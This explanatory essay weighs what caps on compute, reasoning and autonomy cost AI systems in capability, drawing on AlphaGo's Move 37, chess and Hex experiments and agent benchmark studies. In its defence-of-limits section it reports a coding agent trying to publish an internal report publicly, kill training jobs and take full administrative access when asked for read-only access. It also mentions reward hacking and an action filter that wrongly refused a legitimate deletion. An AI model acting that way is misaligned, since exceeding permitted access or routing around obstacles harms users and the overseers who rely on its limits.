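# What limits on compute, reasoning depth and autonomy cost an AI system in capability

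## The limits, the objection to them, and how to state the trade

Developers and regulators sometimes deliberately limit how much computing power an AI system may use, how long or how far ahead it may reason, or what it may do without a person's approval. They do this partly to save money and partly for safety, because people can more easily predict and supervise a system that computes less and acts less freely. The safety limits cause the argument. Critics say they remove what makes a strong system worth having, which is good ideas that no person would have had. Anyone who sets or judges a limit needs some way to compare the useful work lost with the harm prevented.

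### How the systems learn and run

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than a programmer writing code line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that engineers cannot afterwards give the model a goal by editing those numbers by hand. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody uses it and does not change the weights. Training and inference both take computing power, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, while a cluster of chips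 running a model is measured by its speed in FLOP per second.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and every token of it takes computation.

After a model learns to predict text, much of its remaining training is reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game the reward can simply be winning. For an assistant no such score exists, so developers build one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on early assistants at OpenAI, lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: collect prompts and sample answers, train the model on them, collect people's comparisons between answers, train a reward model on the comparisons, and run reinforcement learning against it.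 This reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. A system may learn to score well on the proxy in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, which researchers call reward hacking.

A language-model agent is a language model with tools attached. Software runs each command the model writes, in a terminal, browser or database, and feeds the result back as new text until the task ends. Because these commands are carried out, an agent's mistake can delete a folder, whereas a mistake in a chat produces a bad paragraph.

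### Three kinds of limit

A compute cap is an upper limit on the computing power a system may use, in training or in a single run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose an international treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. No government has adopted it. The ceiling is strict. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models already in use when they wrote, took about four and five times as much compute as it would allow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives a much looser example, with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and a separate cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running the model. It also counts the computation behind a large model toward the total of any smaller model that learns from its output. Otherwise a developer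 could train a large model, teach a small one to copy it, and report only the compute used to train the small one.

Some proposals cap the computing power a company uses for research instead of restricting individual systems, so any loss in capability would be in future models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies devote at most 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

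Limits on reasoning come in several forms. A reasoning budget is the number of tokens of step-by-step reasoning a model may write before it answers. A limit on search restricts the number and length of the action sequences a system explores before it chooses one. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead the system is trained to take rewards into account. Anthropic's *Effort* documents the most familiar current control, a setting with five levels from "low" to "max". Users who lower it get faster, cheaper answers and accept "some reduction in capability". Anthropic says that lower effort reduces the time spent planning, exploring options and re-reading the work. The setting is a soft limit, since the model still reasons at length on hard enough problems. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the total length of a response, including the reasoning. Anthropic offers these controls to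 save time and money, but a safety limit on reasoning would work the same way.

Autonomy is how much a system may do in the world without a person deciding or approving. One way to limit it is to take away a permission. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The other way is to require sign-off, a person's approval before an action takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. A designer can also reserve sign-off for extreme cases. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) sorts every action an agent proposes into allow, deny or ask. It allows the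 agent to read a project file, denies it access to the user's login keys, and asks a person before files are deleted.

### When a limit binds

A limit is binding if it changes what the system does. If a system never uses more than 50,000 tokens, a cap of 100,000 has no effect on its capability or safety.

Some real settings come close to this. According to Anthropic, most of the gain in capability on Claude Fable 5.2 comes by "high", the middle of the five levels, and "max" often adds only a little. On an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, "max" could even lead to overthinking on some tasks. Anthropic sells tokens, so it has no obvious motive for telling customers to buy fewer. But it also says that the gains above "high" vary by task. A limit that has little effect on most tasks may still reduce capability on the hardest ones, which the critics care about most.

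Requiring a user to approve every step adds hours of waiting and changes few outcomes. The agent has to wait even when the answer is always yes, so "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* puts it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which concern harmless commands, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Even when the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, they stopped it only 13.6% of the time.

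Rules can also block actions that nobody meant them to block. In Aravind's test of 14 actions, AgentWall decided 13 as intended. The exception was a command to delete one temporary folder. AgentWall should have referred it to a person, but refused it outright because it began like a command to delete the whole disk. Aravind fairly counts this as a lapse of precision rather than a safety failure, but it was still a small loss, because AgentWall refused legitimate work without preventing any harm.

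### The objection and the defence

A system that only proposes what a competent person would have proposed is worth roughly that person's wages, less the cost of checking its work. Any value a stronger system has beyond that must come from ideas people would not have considered. The standard example is Move 37, played by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which expert commentators first took for a mistake. A system is easy to supervise when its reviewers can guess what it will do, follow its reasons and check the result quickly, and all of this is easiest for ideas they already have. A limit tight enough to make supervision easy therefore removes the unfamiliar ideas first and leaves a mediocre tool. It removes the good ideas along with the bad because reviewers can't tell them apart before anyone has tried them.

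Critics can also argue that whoever sets the limits will tend to set them too tight, because accidents get reported while nobody records the discoveries that a limited system failed to make. Average scores won't reveal the error. If one run in a thousand produces an idea worth more than everything from the other runs, a limit can destroy most of the value and barely change the average score. Even people who want strict limits concede part of this. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

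The defence of limits starts from the same fact as the objection, that a strong system finds things people would not, including bad ones. Anthropic describes three actions by its coding agent that an automatic check blocked inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Each action got around an obstacle in a way the user had not thought of, which is the ability the critics value. Blocking them took away little capability, because the agent then found a safer route or asked the user. Anthropic chose these cases itself,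 so they show that such surprises happen but not how often.

Defenders can add that many limits barely constrain the system, or cut only the last, useless stretch of reasoning. They can also argue that a developer who sets a cap too low can raise it later and get the missed idea then, whereas nobody can recall leaked data. That argument is weaker where delay itself does harm, as with a medical treatment. Both sides can be right about different limits. Deciding between them in a given case requires looking at the runs in which the limit takes effect and judging how much of what it removes was valuable.

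### Capability cost and the "alignment tax"

The capability cost of a limit is the useful performance a system loses because of it, compared with the same system without the limit. Comparing different systems can hide this loss. According to Anthropic, a new model at low effort often beats an older one at maximum effort, so comparing those two would make it seem that limiting effort doesn't reduce performance, when the gain came from the newer model.

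The older phrase "alignment tax" has a similar meaning. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It means the extra cost of an aligned AI system, one that tries to do what people want, over an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a tax that takes all the performance. The phrase reflects a worry about adoption, since developers are more likely to use a safety technique when its tax is low, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out. EA Forum's *alignment tax* records Christiano's two responses, which are to find ways to get people to pay the tax or to reduce it.

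Leike splits the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Lost capability falls under the first of these, which he proposes measuring by how much more computation the aligned model needs at run time to get back to the old score. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, though the method used in the first case gives 30%, since one of the four runs would have happened anyway. The unit is useful because it converts lost quality into money. It fails when a compute cap is binding, because the system may not use the extra computation.

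Research on alignment taxes also suggests that not every safety measure reduces capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. But in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small code-trained models perform worse and the two largest perform noticeably better. On a separate language test, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every model size.

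The scale used to report a loss also matters. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares six families of models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Averaged over 101 languages, the loss ranges from 1.0 to 9.5 percentage points. Guessing scores 50% on this test, so a model that starts at 54% is only four points above chance, and a three-point drop removes most of that margin. The study therefore also divides each loss by the model's original margin over guessing. Capability losses caused by limits on an AI system need the same correction when they are reported in raw points.

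### The test

A limit is worth having when the expected harm it removes exceeds the expected value it removes. "Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Write V for the expected value of the system's work and H for the expected harm, with the subscript 0 for the system without the limit and L for the system with it. The limit passes if

H₀ − H_L > V₀ − V_L.

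Reviewers' pay and the losses from waiting belong on the right-hand side. A very large harm can outweigh everything else. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of useful AI because they think a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who disagrees with them will mostly dispute that probability, or whether the cap would lower it.

In an invented example, a haulage firm uses an agent to draw up 1,000 delivery plans a month. Without a cap, the agent finishes 900 plans within 20,000 tokens of reasoning, 80 more within 60,000, and the last 20 within 150,000. If a cap stops it early, the firm uses the best plan so far. Reasoning between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens makes a plan worth $50 more, and reasoning beyond 60,000 adds another $500. But one in 20 of the runs that pass 60,000 tokens produces a plan that looks excellent because of a hidden breach of the legal limit on driving hours,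 and each such plan costs the firm $30,000. The example ignores the price of the tokens.

| Cap (tokens per plan) | Plans it changes | Value removed per month | Expected harm removed per month | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 100 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |

The cap of 200,000 does not bind. The other two bind and pass the test, but tightening from 60,000 to 20,000 loses $5,000 of good work and prevents no further harm, so the firm should apply the test to each tightening and not only to the cap as a whole. The result also depends on how often long runs go wrong, which the firm may not know. If the rate were one in 100 instead of one in 20, the expected harm would fall to $6,000 and the 60,000 cap would fail the test. The break-even rate is one in 60, and with 20 long runs a month the firm would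 need several months of records to tell whether the agent's rate was above or below that.

Requiring the dispatcher's sign-off might do better than any of the caps. Suppose the dispatcher reviews the 20 longest plans at $100 each, catches 80% of the illegal ones, has those corrected and rejects no good ones. The reviews cost $2,000 and prevent $24,000 of harm, a net gain of $22,000, and the firm keeps its best plans. If the dispatcher catches only 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the net gain falls to about $2,100.

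## What AlphaGo's unexpected move depended on

Move 37, the critics' standard example of an idea no person would have had, is unusually easy to study. DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, published the program's design and measured its strength with various parts removed. We can therefore work out which limits would have blocked the move, and roughly how much capability such limits take away.

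### The move and its reception

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won four. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, explaining that the move shocked people because players learn very young to make it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

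*The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a WIRED report that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, recalls that they spent the next hour or two trying to guess the program's plan. Lee, who went on to lose, took 15 minutes to reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017).

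After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. So it is a model's estimate of what people would do, not a count from real games.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program that plays far above human level, would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. This suggests that the move was good, but it doesn't show how much better it was than the best ordinary move. The difference may have been small. The critics' case therefore depends less on this one move than on how much weaker AlphaGo would be if it could never play such moves.

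### How the program chose it

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had larger networks but worked in much the same way, combining two neural networks with a search.

The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, called the move's prior. DeepMind trained it on about 29 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server, adjusting it to make the moves they chose more likely. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. It gave Move 37 a prior of 1 in 10,000.

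The value network estimates who will win from a given board position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It learned from the results of games that DeepMind's programs played against themselves, so its estimates are based on which positions led to wins rather than on human opinion.

The search explores possible continuations by running many simulations. At each position it has already explored, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

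score = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the move has had so far, P is its prior, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. When a simulation reaches the edge of what the search has explored, the program evaluates the position there. Half of the evaluation comes from the value network, and half comes from playing the game to its end with a fast, crude imitation of human play. The program then averages the result into Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations tried.

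At first the prior dominates the score, so the search explores moves that people would play. But the second term shrinks each time the search tries a move and slowly grows for moves it hasn't tried recently, so an unusual move eventually gets tried. If the results are good, Q becomes the main part of that move's score.

A simplified example shows how this depends on the amount of search. Suppose a position has only two moves, an obvious one with a prior of 0.9999 and a strange one with a prior of 0.0001. The obvious move leads to an even game, so its Q is 0, and an untried move also counts as 0. The search then first tries the strange move after about 10,000 simulations. If the results average 0.2, equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, nearly all further simulations go to the strange move, and it becomes the most-tried move after about 20,000 in total. Because the search plays its most-tried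 move, it would still play the obvious one if it stopped at 15,000 simulations, despite having found that the strange one is better. If it stopped at 9,000, it would never have tried the strange move. DeepMind guarded against the first of these failures by making the match version search longer whenever the most-tried move did not have the best average.

The search takes longer to try the unexpected move when the obvious move is decent. If the obvious move's estimated value, Q, is 0.1 instead of 0, the search first tries the unexpected move only after about 58,000 simulations.

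Bailey infers that Move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its low prior. Bailey credits the value network for this, because the crude playouts imitate people. Bailey adds that a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have played the move, since its practice games might not have explored anything similar. This is an outsider's reading of the published design, but it fits the formula.

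### Less search

A ban on search would certainly have blocked Move 37. Without search, AlphaGo would have played its policy network's first choice, and the network gave Move 37 a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, too low to be that choice. A cap on search would also have blocked the move if the cap ended the search too early, but DeepMind did not publish how many simulations AlphaGo needed to find it.

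The limits also reduce the program's overall playing strength, which Elo ratings measure. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The table gives ratings for two generations of the program at five seconds a move. The later one, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports its ratings.

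| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015), policy network alone | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo (2015), search with simple patterns in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| AlphaGo (2015), complete, on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo as it played Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, complete | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. A gap that size implies that the network alone would beat the complete program about once in 200,000 games, though nobody has played that many. Ratings from programs playing one another tend to run too high, so DeepMind included its matches against people in the calculation. Even a much smaller gap would still be very large.

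Even without search, the network's rating of 3,055 is above the 2,908 that DeepMind used for Fan Hui, a professional. A developer could therefore ban search when the program plays and still have a professional-level player. Banning search in training would probably give a weaker result, because AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by learning to predict which moves its own search would choose. The 2015 policy network, which learned from human play, scored only 1,517 without search, though it was also a smaller and older design. A cap that applies only when a system is in use may therefore leave much of the benefit of earlier search in place. Halving the search also lowers the rating far less than removing it.

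### Imitation of human play

A second way to limit AlphaGo would be to keep its moves close to those people play. The base distribution is the set of actions a trusted source would take, with their probabilities, and here the policy network supplies it. A program that drew its moves from this distribution would play Move 37 once in 10,000 such positions. A rule that excluded every move with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would block it.

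Such a rule would also have blocked the best human move of the match, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. Google gives that move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Imitating typical experts therefore excludes rare human ideas as well as rare machine ones.

To compare imitation with self-play, DeepMind trained one copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games and another through self-play. The copy trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play copy was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both used search, so the imitation-trained copy lost because it had learned from people, not because it lacked lookahead.

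Human play gave AlphaGo useful proposals for moves. Most legal moves in a Go position are bad, so a move with a low prior usually deserves it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random. When DeepMind replaced the policy network with simple patterns, the complete program lost 813 Elo points. DeepMind had also trained a stronger policy network through self-play, which beat the human-trained one in over 80% of games, but the search worked better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo could play Move 37 because human judgement only guided where the search looked first and didn't restrict which move the system could finally choose.

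### A veto by an expert

An expert with a veto might well have blocked AlphaGo's move, since the commentators could not evaluate it and it broke a rule they had all learned as children. Rules like this can keep people from trying good moves for years. Poker professionals rarely made bets much larger than the pot, partly because they associated such bets with bad players, who did make most of them. The program Libratus made such bets against leading professionals in 2017 and beat them, and Dharna and colleagues report that the tactic has since become much more common at high stakes.

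### When the surprising move is a mistake

AlphaGo also made moves that surprised people because they were bad. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee's move 78 and then made a mistake at move 79, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Lee's move, which commentators called brilliant, may have worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly. In a forum thread from that day, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a strong amateur reported that two commentators could not make the move work against correct play.

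The search formula may explain this. AlphaGo applies it to the opponent's replies as well as its own moves, so it does little search on a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 until that reply is played. If that is what happened, the reliance on human play that made Move 37 hard to find also left AlphaGo unprepared for move 78. More search would have helped in both cases.

But more search does not fix every blind spot. Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. In one game analysed in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, this program plays so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90% by move 9. The program then sets a trap that a human would easily see and avoid, and KataGo, despite its confidence, falls into it and loses.

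Attempts to remove these weaknesses have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences, including extra training against the known attacks and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood opponents newly trained to beat the defended program. Even without a deliberate attack, modern Go programs handle large fights and unusual shapes poorly, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an account of training KataGo on a famously hard problem.

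In simpler games, a computer can work out the best move in every position, so errors can be counted exactly. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a program on Connect Four by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. Only 78.5% of its moves were optimal, and it made at least one error in each of 60 games. When they added the correct answers to its training, the figure rose to 84.9%, but the program still didn't play a perfect game. Their program is small, so these percentages are weak evidence about KataGo. But the results show that self-play can produce a strong player that regularly misses the best move.

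A veto could be worth having against an opponent looking for weaknesses, because the person who would have stopped Move 37 would also have stopped KataGo from playing into the trap. In ordinary games, where nobody has trained an opponent to exploit the program, the veto would probably hurt the program's play far more than it helped.

### What people learned from it

A good, surprising move can be valuable beyond the game it wins, because people can copy it. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs passed human level, the professionals' decisions improved markedly. They also played new moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good play.

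A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the change, but Silver gives a specific account of it. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of variations nobody knew. Professionals now study those variations and play them in top competitions. Limiting the programs to human moves would have prevented this benefit too, and measures of the programs' own strength would not have shown the loss.

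### Where Go is a poor guide

In 2026 Hassabis wrote that Move 37 was a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. The example supports one of the critics' points, that a system can start from human habits, test its ideas against results, and find something better than any expert would have proposed. A limit on search or on departures from human play can prevent that. How far this applies to other work depends on conditions that Go meets but most work does not.

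The rules of Go determine who has won, so the score that AlphaGo maximised was exactly what its designers wanted. Most AI systems instead optimise a proxy for what their designers want, and Dharna and colleagues argue that the same creativity can then produce reward hacking. More search generally improves play in Go, but when a proxy is flawed, extra search will also find new ways to exploit the flaw.

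Practice games were also easy to run in large numbers. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its 40-day training run. Its simulator was perfect because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does to the board. If its value network overrated a strange position, later games could correct the error. A hospital cannot run millions of trials to find out whether a strange treatment works, and a search through an inaccurate model of patients may find treatments that work only in the model.

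Finally, a bad move in Go harms nobody, so AlphaGo could take any risk that raised its chance of winning. Dharna and colleagues describe similar risk-taking in the board game Diplomacy, where players command the armies and fleets of rival European powers. Playing England, Meta's program Diplodocus once abandoned all its home territory, which left it unable to build new units, but it later recovered and finished in a very strong position. It also favoured an opening for Germany that depended on France not attacking. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, thinks that he and other experienced players could raise their average results by adopting this opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. His caution probably loses him a few points. The same caution may be justified in a system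 that manages a power grid, where one failure can outweigh years of slightly better results.

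## Measuring what a cap on computation costs

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero with its full search and with no search at all. Someone setting a cap usually has to choose between larger and smaller amounts of computation, so they also need to know how a system performs between those extremes. They can find out by running the same system on the same tasks with several different limits on computation.

### The performance curve

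A graph of score against the logarithm of the computation budget gives every doubling of computation the same width. A straight rising line then means that each doubling adds the same amount to the score, and a flat stretch means that extra computation adds nothing. The capability lost to a cap is the score at the budget the system would otherwise use, minus the score at the cap. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the true loss may be higher.

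METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may choose a different strategy from one expecting to work for a day. Evaluators should therefore tell the agent its budget and start a new run for each budget, instead of stopping a long run partway through. The budget should also include resources other than tokens, such as those used by any experiments the agent runs. Equal gains in score may not be equally valuable, since going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

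### A chess engine at five budgets

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) measured such a curve for a small chess program, using two desktop computers. The program works much like AlphaGo Zero, with a neural network guiding a search. Alsakka kept the network fixed and changed only the number of simulations per move. The last column below converts each rating into the program's expected score against the 12,800-simulation version, counting a draw as half a win.

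| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Expected score against the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 2,448 | 5% |
| 800 | 2,734 | 21% |
| 1,600 | 2,780 | 25% |
| 3,200 | 2,839 | 32% |
| 6,400 | 2,903 | 41% |
| 12,800 | 2,967 | 50% |

Capping the engine at 800 simulations instead of 12,800 lowers its rating by 233 points, from 2,967 to 2,734. Its expected score per game against the uncapped engine is then 1 / (1 + 10^(233/400)), or about 0.21, which is about 21 points in a 100-game match. Alsakka puts the gain at roughly 55 rating points per doubling of simulations, with no sign of flattening. But the first 800 simulations add 286 points, more than the next 12,000 do, so the capped engine keeps over half the benefit of search with a sixteenth of the computation.

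The margins of error on these ratings are wide, at 76 points for 800 simulations and 115 for 12,800. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 95 to 370 points, which would give the capped engine an expected score between 37% and 11%. The ratings come from games against Stockfish, a much stronger engine playing at reduced strength. When Alsakka matched the 3,200-simulation version directly against the 800-simulation one, the gap was 260 points instead of the 105 implied by those ratings, though Alsakka thinks direct matches exaggerate such gaps.

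Imprecise ratings can hide a loss of strength. Alsakka also tried a search that quickly narrowed down to a few moves. Judging by ratings with a margin of error of 89 points either way, it seemed about as strong as ordinary search, and it ran 4.8 times faster. Thousands of direct games from matched openings then showed that it was about 200 points weaker when both used the same number of simulations. Anyone who reports that a cap does not reduce capability should therefore show that their test could have detected a loss. Measuring the gap between two evenly matched engines to within 20 points takes about 1,200 games, or fewer if many are draws.

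### When training replaces search

A cap on search reduces capability less if the developer can compensate with more training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs using the same general method as AlphaGo Zero. Increasing training computation tenfold allowed a program to use about one-fifteenth as much search computation and play equally well, until there was no search left to remove. Each program's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so extra search eventually stopped helping. The boards were small enough for the best programs to play perfectly, and the trade-off may be different in harder tasks.

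In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) replaced all search during chess play with computation done in training. They had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, about 15 billion evaluations, and trained a network to predict the results. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best. Against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895.

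Against other programs, the same network reached a rating of only 2,299. Stockfish reached 2,713 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same limit it had when producing the training data. That 414-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 8% against Stockfish. Banning search would therefore appear to reduce playing strength only slightly in tests against people but substantially in tests against engines. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, this one owed its strength to earlier search, because it was trained on Stockfish evaluations that took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing.

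### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are usually measured by the share of a set of tasks they complete. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models released up to April 2026 on seven such sets. Everything a model read or wrote during a task counted towards its compute budget.

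For five of the sets, the table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the typical maximum in published tests to the study's larger limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |
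| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Their scores look nearly flat because the budget grew by little more than a third. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off by 16 million tokens, but a much lower cap would still reduce it substantially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

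Scores on HealthBench stopped rising within 16,000 tokens for every model. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. On this evidence, a cap of 20,000 tokens would barely affect a system that answers medical questions but would make a software agent nearly useless. McFadyen and colleagues warn that using the extra tokens differently might still raise the medical scores.

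A task counts as solved in these scores if any of the agent's submissions was correct, but a real user often has to rely on one answer. A curve of these scores also can't fall, so it can't show cases where longer reasoning makes the final answer worse.

### Long tasks go first

Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A token cap therefore roughly limits the length of task an agent can finish. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

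AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest models tested on cybersecurity, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

An average score can hide this effect. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks could be solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. If those are the tasks worth paying for, a cap that lowers the average score by eight points could remove most of the system's value. A cap probably also reduces capability more now than it did in these tests, because newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than using fewer tokens.

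### How the system spends its budget

How much a cap reduces capability also depends on how well an agent adapts to it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks, all with Claude Sonnet 4. At 1,000 tokens, making several separate attempts and counting the best solved 80% of the tasks, while repeatedly revising one solution in response to feedback solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, revision did better, solving 93% compared with 78% for separate attempts. At 20,000 tokens, revision solved nearly all the tasks.

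An evaluator who tested only revision would conclude that a 1,000-token cap lowers the score by about 40 points, but an agent that changed its method to suit the cap would lose only about 20. A fair measurement therefore compares the scores of the best method at each budget.

When the cap applies to each run, a user can also start more runs. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed total budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by less than three percentage points, and for three of the newest models it fell. A cap on single runs is therefore easier to get around on short questions than on problems that need one long line of work.

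Extra attempts also help only if someone can pick out the right one. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combining three runs by majority vote raised the score by half a point. Choosing the best run with the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have, raised it by 4.5 points.

### Shortcuts that mislead

Counting how often a system reaches its cap takes much less work than measuring its success rate across a range of budgets, but it can greatly overstate how much the cap reduces capability. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures on a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

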